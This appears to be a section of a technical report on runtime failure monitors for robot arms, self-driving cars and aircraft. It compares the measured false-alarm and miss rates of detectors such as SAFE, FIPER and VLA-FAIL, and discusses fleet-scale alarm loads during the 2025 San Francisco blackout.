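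The more harm a response does when it is unnecessary, the more evidence the system needs before choosing it. Suppose an unnecessary slowdown does 1 unit of harm, an unnecessary stop does 50 and an accident does 10,000, and that slowing down prevents half of all accidents while stopping prevents all of them. Slowing down is then better than continuing if the probability of an accident is above 0.02%, and stopping is better than slowing down if it is above about 1%.

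A conformal p-value does not give the probability of danger, so a p-value of 1% does not mean a 99% chance of danger. Engineers can still set two thresholds on the underlying score. For example, the lower threshold could slow the vehicle in 5% of nominal episodes, and the higher one could stop it in 0.5%. The higher threshold needs at least 199 calibration episodes.

The time available also limits the choice, because detection, decision and manoeuvre all have to finish before the danger arrives. The following pairings are reasonable starting points:

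| Evidence | Time available | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly raised score, with the vehicle well within its safety limits | Several seconds | Slow down and widen the margins |
| A score above the alarm threshold | A second or less | Follow the fallback plan prepared before the alarm |
| An unfamiliar scene in which the machine can safely wait | Up to about 20 seconds | Keep the recovery sets within reach and query a language model |
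| An ambiguous instruction or scene, with the machine safely at rest | Minutes | Ask a person |
| Drift across many episodes | Days | Restrict operation, recalibrate or retrain |

KnowNo's kitchen robot can ask a person for help because it can wait safely for the answer. A drone with a failed camera has to reach a recovery set first. A person can then judge whether the alarm was justified and whether the drone may resume its flight, so that it doesn't resume automatically on weak evidence.

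Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment how to respond to each kind of alert, including what to do immediately, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct the problem. The immediate action protects only one machine. If rain stops one taxiing aircraft, the next will meet the same rain a few minutes later, so the plan should also name who can hold the others at the gate.

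## How often do calibrated alarms err on robots that handle objects?

Much of the measured evidence on calibrated alarms comes from robot arms that pick up, stack and push objects. Their trials are short and repeatable, and the results are easy to label, for example by checking whether a lid is on a pot. Researchers can also collect hundreds of failures safely because a dropped block hurts nobody, whereas doing the same with aircraft would be far too dangerous.

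Many of these arms now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models still fail often. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) put typical success rates at 80–90% on tasks from the training data and 30–60% on new ones.

An episode counts as failed if the robot hasn't finished the task when time runs out, even if nothing has broken, so a failure isn't necessarily dangerous. The miss rates below are shares of failed episodes, and the false alarm rates are shares of successful ones. An alarm just before the time limit still counts as a detection.

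### What the detectors score

SAFE is a small network that takes as input a VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before they are converted into movements. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed episodes, labelled only by outcome, to produce a score that rises when an episode is heading for failure. They had noticed that when one VLA failed, its features moved into the same region whatever the task, which suggested that a score learned on some tasks might work on others. The alarm threshold is a functional conformal band calibrated only on successful episodes, so the calibration puts no limit on the miss rate, even though failed episodes were used to train the score.

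Römer and colleagues built FIPER, which monitors robots trained for a single task and needs no recorded failures. It combines a score for unfamiliar images with one for uncertain plans.

The image score is the difference between the outputs of two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its output on images from successful episodes. The copy is close on familiar images and poor on unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliar images score higher.

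FIPER's uncertainty score is the entropy of many plans that the robot's model generates from the same image. Measuring only how far apart the plans are would be misleading, because going left or right around an obstacle may be equally sensible. If 32 plans form two equal, tight groups, their entropy is 1 bit regardless of the distance between the groups, compared with 5 bits if all 32 end in different places. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high.

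Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use two scores as well, but raise an alarm when either is too high. One score measures how far the VLA's internal features are from those in its training data, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current feature vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in the training data. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training data vary little.

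The other score compares successive plans. A VLA might plan 20 movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so the old and new plans overlap. If they keep disagreeing, the robot is probably in trouble. Seligmann and colleagues smooth this score so that a single change of plan has little effect. The smoothing also slows the score's response, so a sudden, lasting disagreement takes about seven new plans to have half its full effect.

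A large VLA is too slow to generate 32 plans at every step in real time. The two VLA-FAIL scores need only one plan and add 1 to 3 milliseconds to a planning step that takes 77 to 136 milliseconds.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAFE's design but changes its data. It adds new robot episodes, run with extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction, to the training set, the calibration set or both.

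### Measured error rates

The main results for SAFE and SAFECAST use other measures, so this table covers only FIPER and VLA-FAIL. Each rate is an average over tasks. X-VLA and π0.5 are two VLAs, with 0.9 and 3.6 billion parameters:

| Detector and test | Calibration episodes per task | Test episodes | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, three simulated tasks | 50 | 1,500 | 46% | 14% |
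| FIPER, two real tasks | 10 | 40 | 19% | 0% |
| VLA-FAIL with X-VLA, six real tasks | 20 | about 360 | 8% | 13% |
| VLA-FAIL with π0.5, five real tasks | 20 | about 300 | 12% | 32% |

The last row leaves out a sixth task because the published results for it are identical to those for X-VLA, which is probably a misprint.

VLA-FAIL's lower false alarm rates do not show that it is the better detector, because the two detectors were tested differently. Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on familiar scenes and tested it mostly on changed ones, while Seligmann and colleagues drew VLA-FAIL's calibration and test sets from the same recordings. FIPER's rates also come from the per-step threshold, which has no guarantee, and are averages over targets from 1% to 10%. VLA-FAIL used a constant threshold and a 5% target for each score. Römer and colleagues also chose the window lengths and threshold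 type based on results from the test episodes, which makes FIPER look somewhat better than it would on new data.

Some of the rates come from few episodes. FIPER's two real tests included only about 17 failures, and a monitor with a true miss rate of 16% would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. In one of the X-VLA tests, only about 2% of the episodes were successes, so the false alarm rate of zero on that task was based on roughly one episode.

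FIPER's alarms came after 30% of the time limit on average, but that is not always early, because episodes can end well before the limit. In a chair-pushing task, the limit was 22 steps and an average episode lasted 8. The average alarm came at about step 6, when a typical episode was three-quarters over.

Seligmann and colleagues combine timing and precision in a single measure. It also depends on how often the robot fails, so its values cannot be compared across tasks. Gu and colleagues asked people to mark when each failed episode went wrong, and concluded that SAFE can raise an alarm early and possibly before the failure. But in their examples from a real robot arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

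Episode length can also make a detector look better than it is. In LIBERO, a widely used simulator, an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one runs until the time limit. A detector that measured only elapsed time could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly, but it would be useless in practice. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring all episodes of a task over the same length of time. Römer and colleagues found it in an older method, STAC, which compares many alternative plans from successive steps and adds up the differences over the episode. STAC detected failures mainly by their length, so it detected them late.

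### How far false alarms stray from the target

VLA-FAIL's false alarm rates were close to their targets. On the real robots, with each score calibrated to 5%, the rates averaged 5% for the feature score and 7% for the plan score. When an alarm on either score counted, the expected limit was the sum of the two targets, 10%, and the measured rate was also 10%. Seligmann and colleagues picked the 20 calibration episodes at random from the successful ones and tested on the rest, so the calibration and test successes were exchangeable by design.

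Even then, 20 episodes are too few to set a reliable threshold for a 5% target. The threshold is the highest of the 20 calibration scores, so one odd but successful episode can push it so high that the monitor hardly ever raises an alarm. With π0.5, the feature score caught only 3% of the failures on a block-handling task and 1% on a kitchen task. Seligmann and colleagues attribute such results to outliers in the calibration set. The threshold can also be too low. With 20 calibration episodes, there is a 12% chance that the actual false alarm rate is above 10%.

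FIPER's false alarm rates were above target even with its two guaranteed thresholds, partly because many test scenes differed from the calibration scenes. The image score alone did much worse than the combined alarm, raising false alarms in 55% of successful episodes with a constant guaranteed threshold.

An image score should detect a changed scene, but the robot could often cope with the change. Römer and colleagues also suspect that using the same recordings for training and calibration, and having so few of them, contributed to the excess false alarms. The functional band splits the calibration episodes into two groups, which leaves even fewer to set its width. If the ten real episodes were divided equally, five remained for this, too few to support a bound on the false-alarm rate below 1 in 6, or 17%.

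Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. Its false alarm rate was close to the target on two of their five benchmarks and above it on the other three. None of the other detectors kept to the target on all five either.

### New tasks, objects and scenes

The SAFE study is the most direct test of how well a score carries over to new tasks. On LIBERO, each VLA attempted ten tasks 50 times each, and the researchers kept three of the tasks out of training and calibration. On SimplerEnv, another simulator, they kept out one of four tasks for each of two robots, with 100 episodes per task. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed episodes from successful ones. It compares SAFE with a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the same features but trains no network:

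| VLA and simulator | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Distance, familiar tasks | Distance, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

On average, SAFE loses about 3 points out of 100 on new tasks and the distance score loses 13. Most of the difference comes from SimplerEnv, where the distance score is little better than guessing on a new task. With so few new tasks, one difficult task can change the result considerably, so Gu and colleagues averaged over three choices of which tasks to hold out.

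The detectors did worse on a real robot arm. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as unfolding a cloth or pressing a button, and held out three tasks at a time. No detector had an AUROC above 0.64 on the held-out tasks. If the scores of successes and failures were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with that AUROC and a 5% false alarm rate would miss about 87% of failures. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on these more varied tasks have less in common than failures in simulation.

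Results in simulation can be a poor predictor of results on hardware. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, STAC ranked X-VLA's failures above its successes almost perfectly in simulation. On the six real tasks, however, STAC with a calibrated threshold caught none of X-VLA's failures on five tasks and all of them on the sixth.

SAFECAST is an attempt to prepare the detector for such changes. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested it on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. They report the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, averaged over false alarm targets from 10% to 90%:

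| VLA on the real arm | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The added episodes helped with both VLAs, but with π0 even the improved detector had a lower F1 score than a monitor that always raises an alarm. This comparison is a little unfair, because such a monitor gets a high F1 score when most episodes fail, as about 58% did here. The results at strict targets are more informative. At a 10% target with π0, SAFE's F1 score was 0.17. Given the share of failed episodes, this means it caught roughly 9% to 16% of the failures, whatever its actual false alarm rate was. SAFECAST's score of 0.30 means it caught about 18% to 31%.

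With π0, SAFE was trained on only 44 real episodes and SAFECAST on only 76, so some of the improvement may come from having more data of any kind. More data also seems to have helped in another comparison, where a detector trained on simulated episodes, which are much easier to collect, and calibrated on real ones had a higher F1 score (0.52) than one trained and calibrated only on the real arm (0.48).

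The detectors generally did worse when the researchers pooled in further variations in lighting, texture and wording than when they used only extra objects and simple rewording. Engineers therefore need to choose changes that resemble those the robot will meet. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still get worse with other changes, and that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee.

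### Both signals or either one?

Requiring two signals to agree can only reduce false alarms, and accepting either can only reduce misses. If each signal has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the combined rate is at most 5% when both must agree and at most 10% when either is enough. To keep the combined rate at 5% when either is enough, engineers can calibrate each signal to 2.5%, but this needs at least 39 calibration episodes instead of 19.

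The VLA-FAIL results allow a comparison of both rules on the same episodes. The figures below are averages over the 11 combinations of VLA and real task in the earlier table. The row for both signals follows from the other rates, because the episodes in which both raise an alarm are those counted twice when the separate rates are added. As a comparison, the table includes FIPER's entropy score, which Seligmann and colleagues also tested:

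| Alarm signal, each score calibrated to 5% | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of 32 plans | 7% | 37% |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 7% | 33% |
| Unfamiliar internal features | 5% | 49% |
| Disagreement or unfamiliar features | 10% | 21% |
| Disagreement and unfamiliar features | 3% | 61% |

Raising an alarm on either signal works better here than requiring both, because each signal misses many failures that the other catches. The plan score works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements. The feature score more often catches a robot that keeps repeating the same failed action while its plans agree perfectly. A monitor that requires both signals misses many of these failures, and FIPER's rule is stricter still because both scores must be too high at the same moment.

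The simulated results are less useful for this comparison. With X-VLA, the either-or alarm has higher published miss rates than the feature score alone, which is impossible if both use the same episodes and thresholds.

Römer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with FIPER. With functional bands, raising an alarm when either score was too high, instead of requiring both, cut the miss rate from 28% to 2% but raised the false alarm rate from 16% to 82%. The image score caused many false alarms in changed scenes. Requiring a high entropy score as well could prevent these alarms, because the robot's plans stayed consistent.

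Comparing the rules at similar miss rates is fairer, because a loose threshold can offset a strict rule. When FIPER required both signals to raise an alarm and used the loose per-step threshold, it missed 9% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 35%. When it required only one signal and used the strict constant threshold, it missed 7% and had a false alarm rate of 57%. Requiring both signals therefore worked better in these tests, although the alarms came later, after 30% of the time limit instead of 20%.

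The two studies are consistent if the choice between accepting an alarm from either signal and requiring both depends on how each signal errs. When each raises few false alarms but misses many failures, it makes sense to accept an alarm from either. When harmless changes often trigger one of them, the other should confirm the alarm. The consequences of each error also matter. Römer and colleagues suggest that earlier alarms justify more false ones when a robot works close to people, whereas in a warehouse a misplaced object may do no harm and a person has to check every alarm.

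Engineers can compare the "both" and "either" rules fairly by turning each into a single score. They first use separate data to rescale the two signals to a common range. The "both" score is the smaller of the two rescaled values, and the "either" score is the larger. If engineers calibrate each rule's alarm threshold on the highest score from each successful episode, both rules have the same bound on false alarms and only need to be compared on miss rates and delays.

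Neither rule helps when a robot smoothly does the wrong thing in a familiar scene. Seligmann and colleagues give two examples: a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. The second may be common. When Rajaprakash and colleagues told π0 not to do a simulated task, its success rate fell from over 90% to between 50% and 60%, so it apparently carried out the forbidden task in nearly half of the episodes. A separate model that compares the scene with the instruction might detect this, but usually more slowly.

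### What happens after the alarm

In all four studies, the robot carried on after the alarm, and the researchers compared the alarm with the outcome. This is a clean way to measure error rates, but it does not show how many failures a fallback would have prevented. An alarm can come too late for stopping the arm to help, such as after a pot has slipped from the gripper.

Robots can also recover from an error without help. Those in the VLA-FAIL tests could retry a failed step, which is one reason Seligmann and colleagues did not try to mark the moment of failure. If the arm stops at every alarm, it will not finish the tasks it would have completed on a later attempt. Suppose a robot would succeed in 80 of 100 episodes without a monitor, and we add one that ends the episode at every alarm and has the average real-robot error rates of VLA-FAIL. The monitor would interrupt about 16 of the 20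 episodes that would have failed, but also 8 of the 80 that would have succeeded.

If a person can take over or the robot can safely start again, those eight interruptions only delay the task. They may do more harm if the arm stops while holding a full pan over a hot stove. Gu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help after an alarm, and Seligmann and colleagues propose handing control to a human operator. To find out whether any of these responses is safe, researchers would have to let the alarm interrupt the robot and count how often that causes damage.

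## How often do they err in driving and flight?

Most tests of driving and flight monitors use simulators, altered images or small model vehicles, because real crashes are too dangerous to stage. In these tests, monitors usually detect rain, fog or an unfamiliar kind of street, often with few false alarms. They are much worse at detecting when the vehicle's perception network is wrong.

### Which scores work best on driving images?

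In 2026, researchers ran nine common out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on the same simulated and real driving images. They generated the unfamiliar images automatically, using three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to mislead a network. Distance-based detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Density-based detectors estimate how probable the features are, and reconstruction-based detectors try to rebuild the image. The rest use generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

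Distance-based detectors consistently performed best across the datasets, weather effects and attacks. Density-based detectors were close behind, while the other two kinds were more erratic. The comparison used the AUROC, a similar measure based on precision and recall, and F1 scores at five thresholds. An engineer can use these measures to rank the detectors, but not to predict how many false alarms and misses a particular threshold will produce.

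Two other studies support this. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took image features from large pretrained networks and concluded that such features are promising for safety monitors when combined with a good density model. Chen and Wang (2025), in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, found that an object detector in simulated streets became less accurate as its internal features moved away from those of the training data, but they did no road tests.

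The simplest distance score is too slow for a moving car. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), comparing one camera image with 8,160 training images took about 2 seconds, while a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. Practical detectors instead measure the distance to a single central point or a small number of stored examples.

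### Heavy rain in a braking simulator

Cai and Koutsoukos measured the error rates of their emergency-braking monitor in 200 simulated episodes. In each, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. The network that estimates the distance was trained with rain of up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In 92 episodes the rain gradually rose above 20, and in the other 108 it stayed below. The detection delay is the number of frames from when the rain passed 20 to the alarm.

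They also tested the monitor on recordings from a Ford research car, whose camera took seven images per second. In this test, the network estimated changes in the car's heading. The training images came from one cloudy drive on motorways and bridges, and the 50 OOD episodes came from a sunny drive through a residential area. Another 50 episodes were nominal.

In both tests, some settings produced no false alarms and no misses. The table gives the shortest average delay among those settings:

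| Score | Evidence combined | Delay, braking simulator | Delay, Ford recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 5 copies of one frame | 19.8 frames | 11.3 frames |
| Reconstruction error | 10 copies | 18.7 frames | 10.8 frames |
| Reconstruction error | 20 copies | 18.5 frames | 11.3 frames |
| Distance from a central point | 10 frames | 17.8 frames | 10.6 frames |
| Distance from a central point | 15 frames | 14.7 frames | 11.2 frames |
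| Distance from a central point | 20 frames | 13.3 frames | 10.1 frames |

Other settings caused at most two false alarms in the 108 nominal braking episodes and at most two misses in the 92 rainy ones. In the simulator, the delays are 0.7 to 1 second, during which a car at 95 km/h travels 18 to 26 metres. Some of that delay is harmless, because rain only slightly above 20 barely affects the distance estimate. In the Ford recordings, the delay is about 1.5 seconds.

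These error rates are probably too favourable. Cai and Koutsoukos appear to have tuned their thresholds on the same episodes they used for the results. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 108 episodes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.7% per episode.

Although the Ford test used 50 episodes, all the OOD ones came from one drive that differed from the training drive in both weather and surroundings. The result therefore shows only that the monitor can distinguish those two drives. A cloudy residential street or a sunny motorway might be harder to classify.

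### A detector with a memory

Another conformal detector stores a small set of typical training images, called memories, chosen so that every training image resembles at least one of them. A new image's score is its difference from the most similar memory, measured by comparing brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. For the emergency-braking simulator, 141 memories represented about 2,000 training images. Selecting them took ten minutes, compared with about three hours to train an autoencoder. The detector can also highlight the part of the image that differs most from the nearest memory, such as a cyclist where the training images showed only cars.

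The detector combines the p-values of the n most recent frames by taking their harmonic mean:

p = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

If six frames each have a p-value of 0.01, the harmonic mean is also 0.01. An odd road sign that stays in view for six frames therefore counts about as much as one that appears once. This makes the method far less sensitive to the similarity between neighbouring frames. However, evidence cannot build up across frames, because the harmonic mean is never smaller than the smallest p-value.

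In 100 simulated braking episodes, the detector raised an alarm in all 74 with heavy rain and in none of the 26 nominal ones. It also caught every episode with fog, snow or darkness using the same settings, which is better evidence than if the settings had been tuned for each condition. In snow, it raised the alarm later than an autoencoder did, partly because it waits until its window is full. The nominal episodes are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a detector that raised a false alarm in one episode out of ten would still have a 6% chance of raising none in 26.

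The detector did much worse on a small racing car that steers through a corridor using a laser scanner (LiDAR). The car's controllers had learned to drive in a simulator, where every laser beam returns correctly. In the real corridor, shiny surfaces deflected some of the beams, so a controller could mistake a wall for open space. The researchers calibrated the detector on ten runs and tested it on 236, of which 55 ended in a crash.

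The detector used a window of 20 scans and a false alarm target of 0.05% per window. At best, it raised an alarm before about 75% of the crashes, an average of 14 time steps ahead. It also raised false alarms in about 18% of runs. In total, it warned of roughly 41 crashes, missed 14, and raised 33 alarms in runs that would have ended safely.

The 18% is per run, while the 0.05% target is per window. An average run has about 410 scans, which give about 390 windows, so even if the bound holds for every window, up to 20% of runs could have a false alarm. The bound may not hold here, because the system was built on simulated scans, which differ from real ones.

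### Finding the runway and testing the rudder

In their landing study, Dario and colleagues score monitors by whether the runway detector was right, which directly tests whether the detector is wrong more often on unusual inputs. They trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on about 20% of the test images.

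The position monitor, which checks whether the aircraft is inside the permitted approach cone, rejected 23% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, hardly better than rejecting images at random. The image-property monitor did no better. Only the monitor of the network's internal values rejected a clearly higher share of wrong answers than of right ones. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 39%, nine percentage points more than random rejection would have caught at that rate.

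Dario and colleagues also altered the test images in five ways, one of them the fog described earlier, with three levels of severity each. Four more of the altered sets show how much the error rates depend on the condition. The rates are again per image:

| Alteration | Network wrong | Image properties: misses / false alarms | Network internals: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extra brightness | 61% | 0% / 100% | 66% / 25% |
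| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 85% / 22% | 84% / 18% |
| Strong defocus blur | 62% | 0% / 100% | 79% / 40% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 0% / 100% | 94% / 46% |

The image-property monitor rejects every image in three of these sets, but it misses most errors caused by medium frosted-glass blur. This blur evidently leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges within their usual ranges. The other monitor is worse than chance on noisy images, where it rejects 46% of the right answers and only 6% of the wrong ones. Rejecting everything is defensible under strong noise, since the network is wrong four times out of five. Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates on altered images because such images are rare in practice. The study uses single images, so it does not measure detection delay.

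Test pilots can use a more direct method, because instruments can measure the danger itself. In the simulated rudder tests by Feldman and colleagues, that danger was sideways acceleration. Their monitor uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, then checks whether the predicted state is closer to recorded unsafe states or to safe ones.

Feldman and colleagues compared this monitor with several alternatives, all calibrated to the same limits on misses, so a better monitor is one that raises fewer false alarms. Theirs beat a version without the prediction step and a rule based on current sideways acceleration, but not a simple rule based on predicted sideways acceleration. They argue that their general method is still useful where nobody can write the danger down as a formula. This result suggests using a formula where one exists, as it does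 here.

### Is novelty the wrong thing to detect?

Guérin and colleagues argued in 2022 that a monitor should detect the model's errors, whether or not the input is unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the same complaint in its title. The landing figures, from a study Guérin also co-authored, support the argument.

A driving experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos shows the same gap. They simulated 105 runs in which two black lines painted on the road were meant to steer a self-driving car off course at a right-hand corner. Their monitor correctly flagged all 105 runs as OOD, but the lines caused a crash in only 69. Stopping at every alarm would therefore have interrupted 36 runs, about a third, in which the car would have rounded the corner without crashing.

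Cai and Koutsoukos tried to make the alarm track the network's errors more closely by giving more weight to the parts of the image that influence the network's output. In the braking test, this delayed the alarm by about four frames for the reconstruction score and one frame for the distance score. They consider the later alarm more appropriate because the distance estimate is still accurate when the rain first passes the limit. However, the number of false alarms did not fall consistently.

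A more radical approach is to train the monitor on the network's mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a network that finds people in photographs. They labelled an image unsafe if the network missed at least one person. Their monitor compares the network's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a large general-purpose vision model. It learns to make the two match on safe images and differ on unsafe ones.

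The threshold was set for a false alarm rate of 5% per image on familiar photographs and then left unchanged. The table shows the share of people the network found in the images that the monitor accepted. The last column gives the best of four OOD scores in each row, which slightly overstates their performance because an engineer would have to choose one score in advance.

| Test images | No monitor | Failure predictor | Best OOD score |
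|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of all six new kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The objection to OOD detection clearly holds on familiar photographs, where the OOD scores barely improved on having no monitor, because missing a person in an ordinary street scene does not make the image unusual. The failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.93 for separating safe images from unsafe ones, compared with at most 0.54 for three of the OOD scores. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, then at a 5% false alarm rate the failure predictor would miss about 33% of unsafe images and the best of those three OOD scores would miss about 93%.

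One argument for OOD detection is that a failure predictor learns from known failures and may miss new ones. The rest of the table partly supports this. The predictor's improvement over no monitor shrinks from 20 percentage points on familiar photographs to 5 on new kinds of image, and an OOD score does better on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new kinds of image as well, which contradicts its detailed results.

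Zimmermann and colleagues designed their monitor to raise an alarm by default when an image is unfamiliar. It accepts an image only if the two descriptions, each a list of 64 numbers, have a cosine similarity above 0.843. Unfamiliar images can still pass this test because their descriptions are not random. Two unrelated random lists would almost never pass, since their similarity is typically within about 0.125 of zero. In the tattoo images that the monitor accepted, the network found only 12% of the people, so the monitor was wrong to accept many of those images.

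The reply therefore identifies a real weakness but doesn't show that OOD scores are the better choice. The failure predictor still did best on average across the new kinds of image, and it also did best in rain, snow and fog, which matter more for driving than tattoos do. Its AUROC on the new images was 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the best of the three OOD scores. Under the same assumption as before, at a 5% false alarm rate the failure predictor would miss about 67% of unsafe images and the best OOD score about 83%, so neither kind of monitor would be adequate alone.

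The landing monitor that looks inside the network did badly on noisy images, but this does not add to the evidence that failure predictors break down on new data, because Dario and colleagues fitted the monitor only to correct detections, not to failures. They recommend rejecting plainly abnormal images first, then using the monitor for finer decisions. A failure predictor could make those decisions instead, though running a large vision model alongside the main network adds considerable delay. Engineers should judge any combination by the errors it catches, as Guérin and colleagues propose. An OOD score may still be the best available way to catch some of those errors.

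### What staged anomalies can show

Staging an anomaly lets researchers take some measurements that they can't take in ordinary driving. They know the exact frame in which the rain passed the limit, so they can measure the detection delay. They can also give several monitors the same images and repeat the test after changing one setting.

The resulting miss rate applies only to the anomalies that the researchers chose. The memory-based detector caught every camera episode with rain, fog, snow, darkness or painted lines, well over a hundred in all. But these are only five kinds of anomaly, and another hundred rainy episodes would reveal little about a sixth. Even if the five were a random sample of everything that can go wrong on a road, a detector that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of kinds, at 95% confidence. The sample isn't random, because researchers tend to pick conditions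 that a simulator can draw and that they already expect to confuse a network.

Simulated weather may also understate the danger. In the braking simulator, rain changes only what the camera sees, not how the car brakes, so an alarm that comes early enough there might come too late on a real wet road. Unlike in the SODA-MPC and taxiing simulations, the alarm did not trigger a fallback in any of these tests, so they did not measure how many accidents it would have prevented.

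The racing car test comes closest to an unplanned anomaly, because the car's laser scanner picked up reflections in the corridor that nobody had added to test the detector. The same method missed nothing and raised no false alarms in the simulated rain, but in the corridor it gave no warning of about a quarter of the crashes and raised a false alarm in nearly one run in five.

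## What do these error rates mean for a fleet in service?

Danger is rare on real roads, so nearly all the alarms a monitor raises in service can be false, even if it did well in tests. Suppose that 1 episode in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 92% of the dangerous episodes and raises a false alarm in 4% of the safe ones. SODA-MPC's monitor had roughly these detection and false-alarm rates per check in simulation. In a million episodes, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches 92 of them. It also raises 39,996 false alarms, so only about 1 in 436 of its alarms is correct.

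Such an alarm is still useful if the response is mild, because the probability of danger is 0.23% after an alarm, compared with 0.01% before it. Under the earlier assumptions about slowing and stopping, slowing down is worthwhile when the probability of an accident is above 0.02%, and stopping only when it is above about 1%. If every dangerous episode would otherwise end in an accident, this alarm justifies slowing down but not stopping.

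A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but the monitor misses more dangerous episodes. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, 22% of alarms would be correct, but the monitor would catch only 29% of dangerous episodes. Conformal calibration to that rate also needs at least 9,999 nominal episodes.

Requiring a second monitor of the same quality to confirm each alarm has a smaller downside. If the two monitors' errors were independent, the pair would catch 85% of the dangers, and 5% of the confirmed alarms would be correct, which is enough to justify a stop. In practice, the same unusual scene often triggers both monitors, so the gain is smaller.

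### When many vehicles ask at once

If the same fleet makes 20,000 trips a day, it has about 800 false alarms and two dangerous trips daily, and it misses a danger about once every six days. This fleet size is realistic, since the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California in a filing to the state's regulator. If a remote operator needs two minutes for each false alarm, the fleet's false alarms take about 27 hours of work a day. Two operators on duty around the clock could handle that if the alarms came evenly through the day.

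Requests for help will come in bursts, because vehicles in one city meet the same storm or power cut. Suppose 500 vehicles ask for help within ten minutes, and 20 operators need two minutes for each request. Each operator answers five requests in that time, so 100 vehicles get an answer and 400 are still waiting. Clearing the queue takes another 40 minutes even if no new requests arrive, and the average vehicle waits about 20 minutes. Answering everyone within the ten minutes would take 100 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A vehicle waiting in a traffic lane may also block others, which then ask for help and lengthen the queue.

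An average false alarm rate does not show whether false alarms are spread out or happen all at once. A rate of 4% per trip could mean that 4% of trips have a false alarm every day, or that all of them do on one day in 25 and none do on the rest. The conformal guarantee does not limit the number of false alarms during a citywide power cut, because trips that day are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

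### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it may proceed, then waits for the answer. The operator gives guidance but does not steer the car.

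Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, when fewer cars needed an answer at once.

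According to Waymo's account in the later filing, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests rose well above their usual volume, and some cars stood at dark intersections while waiting for responses. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, an average of almost two per car. Some reporters mistook the stops for cars and wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and someone had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams.

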